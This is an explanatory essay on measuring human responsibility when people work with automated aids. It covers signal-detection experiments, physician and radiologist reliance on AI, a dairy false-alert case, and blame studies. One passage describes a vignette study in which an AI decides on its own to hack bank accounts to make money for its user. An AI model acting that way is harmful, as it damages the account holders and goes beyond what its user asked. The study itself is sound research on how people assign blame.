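| Operator ignores the aid | 260 | 260 |
| Operator always obeys the aid | 700 | 220 |
| Operator combines both sources rationally | 707 | 419 |
| Human share when combining rationally | 12% | 73% |

An operator who obeyed the aid with a β of 0.03 would do worse than one who ignored it, even though the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. The aid still has useful information, but its yes-or-no verdict leaves most of it out. An alarm could mean that the aid's reading was typical of a defective item or only slightly suspicious, and the operator cannot tell which. The verdict reduces uncertainty about whether an item is defective by 0.17 bits, compared with 0.44 bits for the aid with a β of 1.

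An aid that raises too few alarms causes the opposite problem. With a β of 33, it would flag only 144 of every 1,000 items, and 98 percent of those would be defective. The operator could safely reject nearly all of them, but would have to examine the other 856 carefully, because 30 percent of them would be defective.

In both cases, the human share is high because the aid leaves more of the work to the operator. Switching from the aid with a β of 1 to the one with a β of 0.03 would raise the share from 12 to 73 percent, but even a perfectly rational operator would lose 288 points per 1,000 items.

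## The share that real operators take

Unlike the perfectly rational operator, real operators must learn from experience how accurate an aid is, and they may misjudge the aid or themselves. Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments to see how much difference this makes. They compared theoretical responsibility with measured responsibility, the share they calculated from what participants did.

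### The inspection task

Participants played a factory worker who checks items for defects. On each trial, a rectangle appeared on a screen, and the participant clicked "Accept" or "Reject". Defective items were taller on average than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. The rectangle appeared in a different place each time so that participants couldn't mark a cutoff with a finger on the screen. A small square above it showed the aid's classification, red for defective and green for intact.

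The proportion of defects and the points for each outcome were the same as in the earlier inspection case. After every trial, the screen showed whether the answer was right. Participants received 40 shekels (about $12) and entered a lottery for another 100, with a better chance of winning for higher scores.

Douer and Meyer asked participants to compare two aids that the factory might buy. Each participant did 100 trials with each aid. The first 50 were for learning, and only the score in the last 50 counted.

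Experiment 1 had 60 students from Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers. Douer and Meyer varied how much the heights overlapped to give half the students a d' of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student worked with one aid of each sensitivity, and half started with the better one.

Experiment 2 had 30 students, all with a d' of 1. They had two aids, both with a d' of 2.3. One aid used a β of 1, which suited the students' payoffs, and this condition repeated one from Experiment 1. The other aid used a β of 0.03 and flagged almost four items in five.

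| Experiment | Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Aid's β | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 73% | 85% |

The shares moved in the directions the model predicts. In Experiment 1, participants took a smaller share with the better aid, and the more sensitive participants took a larger share with either aid. But both effects were about half as large as predicted. Switching to the better aid lowered the measured share by an average of 28 points instead of the predicted 49, and higher sensitivity raised it by 11 points instead of 27.

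Experiment 2 tested a less obvious prediction, that people who are poor at the task's visual judgments would take a much larger share of the responsibility when a very good aid has different priorities from theirs. Their share rose as predicted, almost doubling.

Both large errors occur when a weak operator works with a strong aid. The model predicts a human share of 12 percent, but two separate groups of students took 46 and 43 percent.

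### Overruling a better aid

To find out what these students did differently from the rational operator, Douer and Meyer estimated their cutoffs, the heights above which they rejected an item. They also calculated the combined sensitivity that each operator and aid achieved together. The results for Experiment 1 were:

| Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Distance between cutoffs: best | Actual | Combined sensitivity: best | Actual |
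|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

An operator who ignored the aid would use the same cutoff whatever colour the square was, so the distance between the two cutoffs shows how much weight the operator gives the aid. Weak operators with a strong aid should have set their cutoffs 3.9 apart but set them only 2.0 apart. The combined sensitivity of operator and aid was 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3, so these operators would have done better to ignore the rectangles and click whatever the square indicated.

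Experiment 2 gives the positions of the cutoffs as well as the distance between them. The best ones were −1.95 after a red square and +1.95 after a green one, and the students averaged −1 and +1. That is enough to account for the whole difference in the human share. For an operator who held steadily to cutoffs of −1 and +1, the expected counts per 1,000 items are:

| | Operator rejects | Operator passes | Total |
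|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 378.5 | 46.5 | 425.0 |
| Green | 50.5 | 524.5 | 575.0 |
| Total | 429.0 | 571.0 | 1,000 |

The joint entropy is 1.442 bits, H(Y) is 0.984 and H(X) is 0.985, so the human share is (1.442 − 0.984) / 0.985, or about 47 percent. This operator overrules the aid 97 times, 39 times when the aid is wrong and 58 times when it is right. The extra responsibility therefore lowers the score to about 652 points, compared with 700 for someone who always obeys the aid and 707 for the rational operator.

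Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability compared with the aid's, as people in earlier signal detection experiments also tended to do, especially when they performed badly. This is plausible, but the students did know that the aid was better. In Experiment 2 they rated its ability to tell good items from bad at an average of 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and their own at 4.1. They seem not to have realized how little a weak second opinion adds to a strong one.

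They also had little chance to learn that they were interfering too much, because they probably saw too few wins and losses to tell. In a block of 50 trials, the rational operator would overrule this aid less than once, while an operator with cutoffs of −1 and +1 would do so about five times and be wrong about three of those times.

Poor use of the aid is also only part of the explanation. The students with a d' of 2.3 who worked with the weak aid placed their cutoffs the right distance apart, but their combined sensitivity was only 2.1, less than they should have reached alone. Perhaps their cutoffs drifted from trial to trial, or they misjudged some of the heights.

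With the aid that flagged almost everything, the students made a different mistake. Their cutoff after a red square was nearly right, at −0.1 instead of −0.4. A green square from this aid was correct 99 percent of the time, so after seeing one they should have rejected only items with a reading above 4.6, which hardly ever occur. Their cutoff was 0.6. Of every 1,000 items, 214 would get a green square, and an operator with that cutoff would reject about 30 of them. On average, fewer than one of those 30 would be defective.

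Alarm researchers call responding to an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". The students complied about as much as they should have but relied far too little. Again, they had few examples to learn from, since a block of 50 trials contained only about 11 green squares.

With this aid, however, operators were right to take a large share. An operator who obeyed the aid would score 220 points per 1,000 items, while one who used the students' average cutoffs would score about 345. The rational operator would score 419 with a share of 73 percent. So the students, with a measured share of 85 percent, made better decisions than they would have by obeying this aid, whereas with the other aid their measured share was 43 percent and they made worse decisions than they would have by obeying it.

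### What a correlation of 0.98 means here

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares and conclude that the model describes real as well as ideal behaviour. The figure is correct but easy to overinterpret.

A correlation measures how close a set of points lies to a straight line, and any rising line will do. If the model had predicted 30 points too little in every condition, the correlation would be the same. The line that best fits these six points is roughly:

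measured share = 37 + 0.58 × predicted share

If the predictions were accurate, a line fitted to the measured shares against the predicted ones would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Instead, a fall of 10 percentage points in the predicted share went with a fall of only about 6 in the measured share. The predictions missed by 17 points on average. Guessing 66 percent for every condition, the average of the six measured shares, would have missed by 16.

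That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could have known the average in advance, and a constant guess would not show which aid leaves more to the operator. The model put the conditions in almost exactly the right order. That may be enough for a designer who wants to know which of two aids will leave operators with more influence, but not for one who wants to know how much influence they will have.

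The six averages also provide fewer than six independent tests, because two of them come from the same combination of operator and aid, and each student contributed to two averages. Each average covers 30 students, so the figures do not show how well the model predicts what any one operator will do.

The errors matter most for Douer and Meyer's conclusion that when a system is much better than the people who use it, the human share will almost inevitably be small. That is true of rational operators, but neither experiment used an aid more than 2.3 times as sensitive as the operator, and at that ratio the students' share was still over 40 percent. People may keep taking a substantial share of the decisions even when they have an excellent aid, and make those decisions worse. Douer and Meyer do warn that operators who feel they have no real influence may interfere more than they should.

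### How much the operators thought they had contributed

After finishing with each aid, the students filled in a questionnaire. Three items on their own contribution covered whether they had used the aid's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own judgment, and whether they could have done as well without them. Douer and Meyer averaged the answers into a subjective responsibility score from 1 to 7.

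| Operator's d' | Aid | Measured share | Subjective responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d' = 2.3, β = 1 (Experiment 2) | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 | d' = 2.3, β = 1 (Experiment 1) | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | d' = 2.3, β = 1 | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 | d' = 1, β = 1 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | d' = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 85% | 4.2 |
| 2.3 | d' = 1, β = 1 | 85% | 4.9 |

The two columns rise together, with a correlation of 0.94, which is evidence that the students could tell when they were contributing more and when less. Douer and Meyer go further and conclude that the students judged their contribution quite accurately. But a questionnaire score of 4 does not correspond to any particular percentage, so we can't tell whether the students thought their share was larger or smaller than it was.

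Douer and Meyer put the two measures on a common scale to compare them, and the rescaled values in Experiment 2 were identical. This match is a product of the rescaling, because the experiment had only two conditions and the usual methods of rescaling turn any two pairs of numbers into the same pair if both pairs are in the same order.

Douer and Meyer then examined what led students to feel they had contributed. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through intermediate variables. They tested whether the combination of operator and aid affected subjective responsibility through the student's measured share, the student's rating of the aid, and the student's rating of their own ability.

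The rating of the aid was the most important of the three factors, accounting for half of the indirect effect in Experiment 1 and about three quarters in Experiment 2. The measured share accounted for between a fifth and a third. So the students seem to have judged their contribution mainly by how good they thought the aid was, and less by what they had done themselves.

The evidence for that order of events is weak, because the students rated the aid and their own contribution in the same questionnaire. A student who remembered rarely overruling the aid might have concluded that it must be good. The students' ratings also didn't match the aids' sensitivity. They rated the aid with a β of 0.03 only 3.6 for its ability to tell intact items from faulty ones, against 5.9 for the other aid, although the two had the same d', perhaps because a red square from the first aid was right only half the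 time.

If Douer and Meyer are right about the direction, an aid with an inaccurate reputation could give operators an inaccurate sense of their own responsibility. They suggest giving operators continuous feedback on the aid's accuracy, their own accuracy, and their actual share of responsibility.

Last, the students rated how strongly they agreed that "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when working with the aid. Their answers followed the same pattern as their ratings of themselves, falling in Experiment 1 from 5.9 with the weak aid to between 4.3 and 5.0 with the strong one. Douer and Meyer infer that people judge others in the same position much as they judge themselves. In every condition, though, the students agreed more strongly that a human remains responsible than that they had contributed much, perhaps because the word "responsible" made them think of the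 worker's duties. All of them had just done the task, so outside observers might answer differently.

### Following right and wrong advice

Students judging rectangles may not behave like professionals in their own field. Most studies of professionals count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, instead of calculating a human share. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the first as over-reliance and the second as under-reliance.

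These counts need a benchmark before they can show whether people trust an aid too much. In the inspection case, the aid makes 125 mistakes per 1,000 items, and the rational operator corrects about 9 of them. By the usual definition, this operator over-relies on the aid in 93 percent of the cases where it is wrong, although no other policy would earn more points. The operator with cutoffs of −1 and +1 corrects 39 of the aid's mistakes but scores lower overall.

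It therefore helps to ask, as Douer and Meyer did with combined sensitivity, whether people with an aid do better than the aid would alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for this comparison. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language-model assistant, with passages from its sources.

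With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and it was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

The counts also show how accurate CORA was. The physicians were right at first in 521 of 736 cases, and CORA was wrong in 48 of those, so both were right in 473. Adding the 171 cases in which only CORA was right gives 644, or 87.5 percent. A physician who always copied CORA would therefore have scored about 5 percentage points higher than the average physician who used judgment. The same was true of the weak operators with the strong aid.

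The physicians rejected right advice and accepted wrong advice at nearly the same rate, just over a third of the time. Rejecting right advice cost them more because CORA was usually right: they held on to 61 wrong answers that it could have corrected and gave up 17 right answers because of its mistakes. (The published counts record whether each answer was right, not which option the physician chose, so they do not yield a human share.)

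Other recent experiments produced the same result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overruled it in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they overruled was right. That works out to an accuracy of about 64 percent, 11 points lower than if they had accepted all the advice. More detailed displays made them agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

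In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers used an AI that was 85 percent accurate, which was better than any of them did alone. All of them improved with its advice, but only 24.7 percent matched the AI's accuracy. This fell to 18.5 percent when a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on the AI. Some under-reliance may therefore come from people not wanting to look dependent on the aid, rather than from misjudging it. The model's rational operator does not have this motive.

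Yet professionals can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on automation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 percent when the suggestion was correct to 20 percent when it was wrong, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82 to 46 percent.

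People's earlier experience with the aid probably explains part of the difference from Douer and Meyer's results. Their students saw it make mistakes from the start, with feedback after every trial, while the radiologists began with a run of perfect suggestions. Similarly, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found that participants in a simulated hiring task checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly if the instructions warned them that it could make errors. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect.

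People also rely more on advice that looks convincing. When the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice in 77 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. But they also gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 2 of 25 when they didn't. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated whether the answers were supported. Still, the results suggest that the same people can trust an aid too little on some questions and too much on others.

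People working with an aid that is better than they are often do worse than the aid alone, and this laboratory result seems to hold outside the laboratory too. The explanation that they rely on the aid too little holds only for some aids and some cases. Where the person is the better judge, frequent disagreement with the aid is desirable. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, a majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and the majority was right on 76 of them.

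### A human share from hospital records

For one large hospital system, the published figures are detailed enough to calculate a human share. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on chest scans. It flags a scan or leaves it unflagged, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Over the 62,915 scans taken after the AI arrived, the results were:

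| | Radiologist finds a clot | Radiologist finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| AI flags nothing | 1.6% | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| Total | 10.5% | 89.5% | 100% |

The four inner cells give a joint entropy of 0.671 bits. The AI's verdicts have an entropy of 0.488 bits and the radiologists' diagnoses 0.485. The human share is (0.671 − 0.488) / 0.485, or about 38 percent.

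The radiologists disagreed with the AI on only 3.3 percent of scans, but clots are rare, so these disagreements make up a large part of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. The AI had not flagged about one in seven of the clots that the radiologists diagnosed.

The other 62 percent should not be attributed to the AI, because many of the agreements must be diagnoses that the radiologists would have made anyway. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same images, and a large clot is visible to both. In 99.7 percent of cases, the typical radiologist had already opened the scan when the AI's alert arrived.

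A German study of breast cancer screening shows how the formula treats agreement of this kind. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that tags unsuspicious mammograms as "normal". The AI processed every woman's images, but radiologists saw the tags only if they chose to use a particular viewer, so the tags for the other women went unseen.

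| | Tags visible to at least one radiologist | Tags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, of those tagged "normal" | 1,905 of 154,891 | 1,162 of 107,164 |
| Recalled, of the rest | 9,698 of 105,848 | 6,565 of 93,915 |
| Uncertainty about recall, H(X) | 0.263 bits | 0.235 bits |
| Uncertainty once the tag is known, H(X\|Y) | 0.236 bits | 0.217 bits |
| Human share | 90% | 92% |

Where the tags were hidden, the human share should be 100 percent, because the AI could not have influenced anyone. The formula gives 92 percent because the AI and the radiologists tended to find the same images suspicious. When the tags were shown, the share was only 2 points lower, and even that difference may have other causes, because the radiologists chose when to use the viewer. In the lung scans, the AI and the radiologists agreed far more closely, so the 38 percent could understate the radiologists' contribution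 by a wide margin. The lung scans had no comparable group with hidden flags from which to estimate how much.

Changes over time within one hospital system are easier to interpret because the images and the task stay much the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected about 30 percent of the AI's flags in the first year and 12 percent by the second. Throughout, the radiologists diagnosed clots in 2 to 3 percent of the scans that the AI had not flagged. If that rate stayed at its overall average and the AI flagged the same proportion of scans throughout, the human share fell from about 48 to about 35 percent.

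The students in the laboratory, who had only 50 practice trials with each aid, may have been at the beginning of a similar decline. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists could have learned from their patients' results that the flags were usually right, or could have stopped checking the flags carefully. The human share would fall in the same way in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing how many of the flags that radiologists rejected in the first year and accepted in the second were correct.

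## Felt responsibility and blame from others

People who assign blame after something goes wrong don't usually calculate the human share of responsibility. Douer and colleagues examined a common fault at an Israeli cheese factory to see how far these judgments can differ from the ResQu measure.

### A false alert at the dairy

An operator and a shift supervisor manage the factory's 30 milk tanks from a control room. When a tank runs out, a sensor triggers an "empty" alert, and the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and triggers the alert for a tank that still has milk in it. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts to release green liquid. The operator can avoid this by checking the tank first, but that means leaving the control room for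 15 minutes to climb a ladder and open the lid.

To find the best policy, Douer and colleagues first estimated how often the alert is right. A tank of milk lasts about four hours and cleaning takes another hour, so each tank produces 4.8 genuine alerts a day. Over a working month of 27 days, the factory has almost 3,900 genuine alerts and one false alert, so an alert is right about 99.975 percent of the time.

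Operators also have some information of their own, because they connect the pipes when a tank is refilled and may remember doing it. They estimated that they could tell whether a tank was empty 90 percent of the time, which makes them far less reliable than the alert. If the alert indicates that a tank is empty and the operator believes it is not, the operator has only a 0.22 percent chance of being right, by Bayes' rule.

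Flushing a tank that still has milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels (about $1,500), and a needless check costs 750 shekels in lost production. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected costs are:

Flush: 0.0022 × 5,040 = about 11 shekels

Check: 0.9978 × 750 = about 748 shekels

The best policy is therefore to comply with every alert. The alert then fully determines what the operator does, so H(X|Y) and the human share are both 0. Douer and colleagues did not estimate the monetary cost of damage to an operator's reputation, but it would have to be very large to change the result, because a ruined tank would need to cost more than 330,000 shekels before a doubtful operator should check.

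This zero is a theoretical responsibility. Douer and colleagues did not record how often real operators checked a tank, and any operator who checked one would have a measured share above zero.

Douer and colleagues then asked five employees, each in a different role, to rate an operator's responsibility for the loss in three scenarios. In the first, the operator flushed a tank immediately after an alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. In the second, a tired operator remembered filling the tank some hours earlier, found the alert plausible and ruined 400 litres, worth 2,000 shekels. In the third, the operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the tank was empty and the delay cost 750 shekels.

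| Employee | Flushed 2,000 litres | Flushed 400 litres | Checked an empty tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Production line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

In the first scenario, everyone except the operator considered the operator fully responsible for following the policy that is best under the model. Three of the five held the operator responsible both for trusting the alert and for doubting it.

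With only one person in each role, we can't tell whether the ratings reflect people's jobs or their personal opinions. Some raters also had an interest in the answer. The operator, for example, was judging someone with the same job. Douer and colleagues describe the answers as anecdotal.

The employees may also have meant something different by "responsible". The question was about responsibility for the losses, and the operator's duties include choosing how to respond to an alert. Someone thinking of this role responsibility could answer "100 percent" and still agree that the operator had no sensible alternative.

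### What the average leaves out

In the first scenario, the shift supervisor had filled the tank about half an hour before the alert, but the calculation leaves this out. Genuine alerts outnumber false ones by almost 3,900 to 1 overall, but a tank that normally lasts four hours should rarely be empty after 30 minutes. With 10,000 shekels at stake, paying 750 shekels for a check is worthwhile unless genuine alerts so soon after a refill outnumber false ones by more than 13 to 1. Someone who knew about the refill would probably have been right to check.

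The supervisor knew, but was out of the control room on another task. The supervisor, the quality assurance manager and the financial officer all thought the operator should have consulted him. A call would have saved the milk, but the operator had no obvious reason to single out this alert from the thousands of others that month. Calling before every flush would save at most one tank a month, or about 1.3 shekels per alert. Since a minute's delay costs 50 shekels, each call would have to take less than two seconds to be worthwhile.

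Showing the time of the last refill next to the alert would be a better solution. The model puts the operator's share of responsibility at zero only because it assumes that the operator's doubts are always 90 percent accurate, whether the refill was half an hour or four hours ago. Operators who reliably remembered recent refills should sometimes check, and their share would then be slightly above zero.

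### Judging oneself and judging others

Douer and colleagues compare the ratings at the dairy to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. They say their earlier laboratory work also found that people attribute more responsibility to others than to themselves. But according to the later version of the paper on that work, participants judged others much as they judged themselves.

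The two versions analyse the same questionnaires differently. In the first, Douer and Meyer compared the raw scores. For example, students using the better-suited aid in Experiment 2 rated their own contribution at 2.3 out of 7 on average, but their agreement that a human remains responsible at 4.0. Douer and Meyer took this gap as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves, although the second question may have made the students think of the worker's duties.

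The later version puts both sets of scores on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling removes any overall difference between the two sets, so the comparison cannot show that people judge themselves and others alike. The dairy study cites the first version, which explains the contradiction, but neither analysis settles the question.

In a fair test, participants would answer the same questions about the same person's work. Douer and Meyer (2022) ran such a test in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, with 60 engineering students in 30 pairs. One student in each pair, the actor, did the inspection task from the earlier experiments. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and could see the rectangles, the aid's classifications, the actor's choices and the results.

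All the actors had a d' of 1 and used both a weak aid (d' = 1) and a strong aid (d' = 2.3). Half the pairs started with the weak aid and half with the strong one. After working with each aid, the actor and the observer went to different parts of the laboratory and filled in identical questionnaires.

The actors' measured share was 81 percent with the weak aid and 49 percent with the strong one, compared with predictions of 69 and 12 percent. These figures are close to those for students who had worked unobserved, so having another student watch apparently made no difference. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

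| | Actors, weak aid | Actors, strong aid | Observers, weak aid | Observers, strong aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's ability | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Actor's ability without the aid | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Actor's responsibility | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Averaged over both aids, actors and observers rated the actor's responsibility almost the same, at about 3.5 and 3.7 respectively. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people generally hold others more responsible than themselves.

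The observers saw a smaller difference between the aids than the actors did. Switching to the strong aid lowered the actors' ratings of their own responsibility by 2 points and the observers' ratings by 1.1. At the end, the students also rated which aid the actor had relied on more, with 4 meaning no difference and 7 meaning the strong aid by far. The actors averaged 6.2 and the observers 5.0.

Douer and Meyer conclude that observers give too little weight to the aid's abilities. This is plausible, because an observer can see that an actor agreed with the aid but not whether the aid changed the actor's mind. But the questionnaire has no correct answers, so the actors may have exaggerated the difference.

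Douer and Meyer predicted that observers would overrate the actor's responsibility, particularly with the weak aid, because mistakes would be common. Instead, the observers' rating was slightly lower than the actors'. The two groups disagreed more about the aid itself. The actors considered the weak aid worse than themselves, although it was as sensitive as they were. Observers who saw the weak aid first rated it 5.0, while those who had just watched the strong aid rated it 3.6.

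Douer and Meyer infer from these ratings that actors attribute bad outcomes to the aid and that observers attribute them to the actor. The evidence is indirect, because participants were not asked who was to blame for a mistake.

The result for the strong aid is the most relevant to the dairy, where the alert was much more reliable than the operator. Observers in the laboratory rated the actor's responsibility only 0.6 points higher than the actor did, but they had watched every trial. A manager may hear only about the ruined tank and never notice the thousands of alerts that operators were right to obey, so Douer and Meyer suggest that more distant observers could have a larger bias.

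### Blame for crashes and crimes

Research on cars addresses blame more directly. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, then encounters an unfamiliar situation and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes. In different versions, the driver had been paying attention, using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming.

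Participants understood that distraction made the crash harder to avoid. On a 100-point scale, they rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness of the situation, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. But a driver's perceived ability to avoid the crash did not significantly affect how much responsibility participants assigned. They held the driver much more responsible than the car or its manufacturer in every version, and they did not shift responsibility to either when the driver was less able to react.

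Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome. One could reply that a driver who chose to read the news deserves blame for that choice, as does the driver with epilepsy who knew the risk. This reply is weaker for a driver whose mind wandered, because mind-wandering is hard to prevent during long periods of monitoring. Participants nevertheless blamed the news-reading driver and the mind-wandering driver about equally.

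Assigning someone to supervise an AI may itself attract blame to that person. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged a supervisor more responsible for an AI's wrongdoing when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They judged the other potentially liable parties more responsible when it was autonomous.

People don't always blame the human most, however. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. About 160 participants read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100:

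| Version | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants gave the higher ratings to whoever decided to hack the accounts. They distinguished between making a decision and carrying it out, as in the ResQu model. But the two causal ratings add up to well over 100 in every version, so the ratings are not shares of a fixed total. Participants gave the user almost 50 points of blame even when the AI had chosen the goal.

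In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When another version mentioned the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as an important cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. How much people blame a user or operator may therefore depend partly on whether anyone mentions the system's developer.

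### Moral crumple zones

In accidents involving automation, the nearest operator is often the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology, and of those who built and manage it, by shifting blame to the operator. This can happen without anyone intending it.

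One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Operators inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. Less attention went to the problems with the display and the managers' decision to keep the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

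The ResQu model can identify a moral crumple zone like the one at the dairy, where an operator is blamed but has no influence under the best policy. Three Mile Island is harder to analyze because the operators overrode an automatic safety system and made the accident worse. If an analyst counted only the automatic pumps as the automation's output, the operators would appear to have had a lot of influence. Their share would be much smaller if the analyst also included the misleading reading, and if trained operators would normally have responded to it in the same way.

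Douer and Meyer cite Elish's work as a warning to designers who keep a human in the loop for emergencies that the human cannot handle. Outsiders may then hold that person responsible when the system fails.

### How overseers feel when their options shrink

Restricting an operator's options may prevent mistakes, but it can also change how the operator feels about the outcome. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or disabled some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

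Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those with more. They also felt that they had less causal influence and knew less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions.

The human share would follow a different pattern. If Y is the set of actions that the AI left available, and participants chose each of the six actions equally often overall, the share would be 0 with one available action, at most 39 percent with two, at most 77 percent with four, and 100 percent with six. These figures ignore the few cases in which participants rejected every option. The participants' sense of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they had a choice, and much less on how many actions they could choose from.

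Another possible explanation is that participants in the other groups felt more responsible because they had made more mistakes of their own by the time they answered the questionnaire. The group with one action made better decisions in the first nine emergencies because the AI always left the correct action available.

Performance improved significantly only when the AI left participants a single action, which was also when they felt least responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to preserve a feeling of responsibility by offering pseudo-choices. For example, adding a clearly unsuitable second action could make an overseer feel more responsible without giving them more useful influence over the drone.

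## Responsibility for a single past event

The human share is an average over many decisions, but people usually ask who was responsible after one decision has gone wrong. In the inspection task with the strong aid, a rational operator has a share of 12 percent and passes about 49 defective items in every 1,000 inspected. In about 46 of these cases, the aid raised no alarm and the operator agreed. In the other two or three, the aid flagged the defect and the operator overruled it. An inquiry would treat these two kinds of mistake very differently, but the 12 percent share does not distinguish between them.

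Courts face a similar problem when someone blames an illness on a toxic substance. Even with evidence that the substance can cause such illnesses in general, the plaintiff must still prove that it caused this particular one. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* reproduces this rule from an influential summary of American law.

### Degree of responsibility

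Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for single events. It depends on how close a person's action came to making the difference:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that person's action. If no such changes exist, the degree of responsibility is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, but if five had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the six remaining supporters could have reversed it. N is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six supporters would have a degree of 1, and the five who voted for the loser a degree of 0.

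These degrees add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of a whole. They also do not reflect the size of each contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Removing either load would have saved it, so by their definition each person has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern print 1/2, apparently by mistake. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

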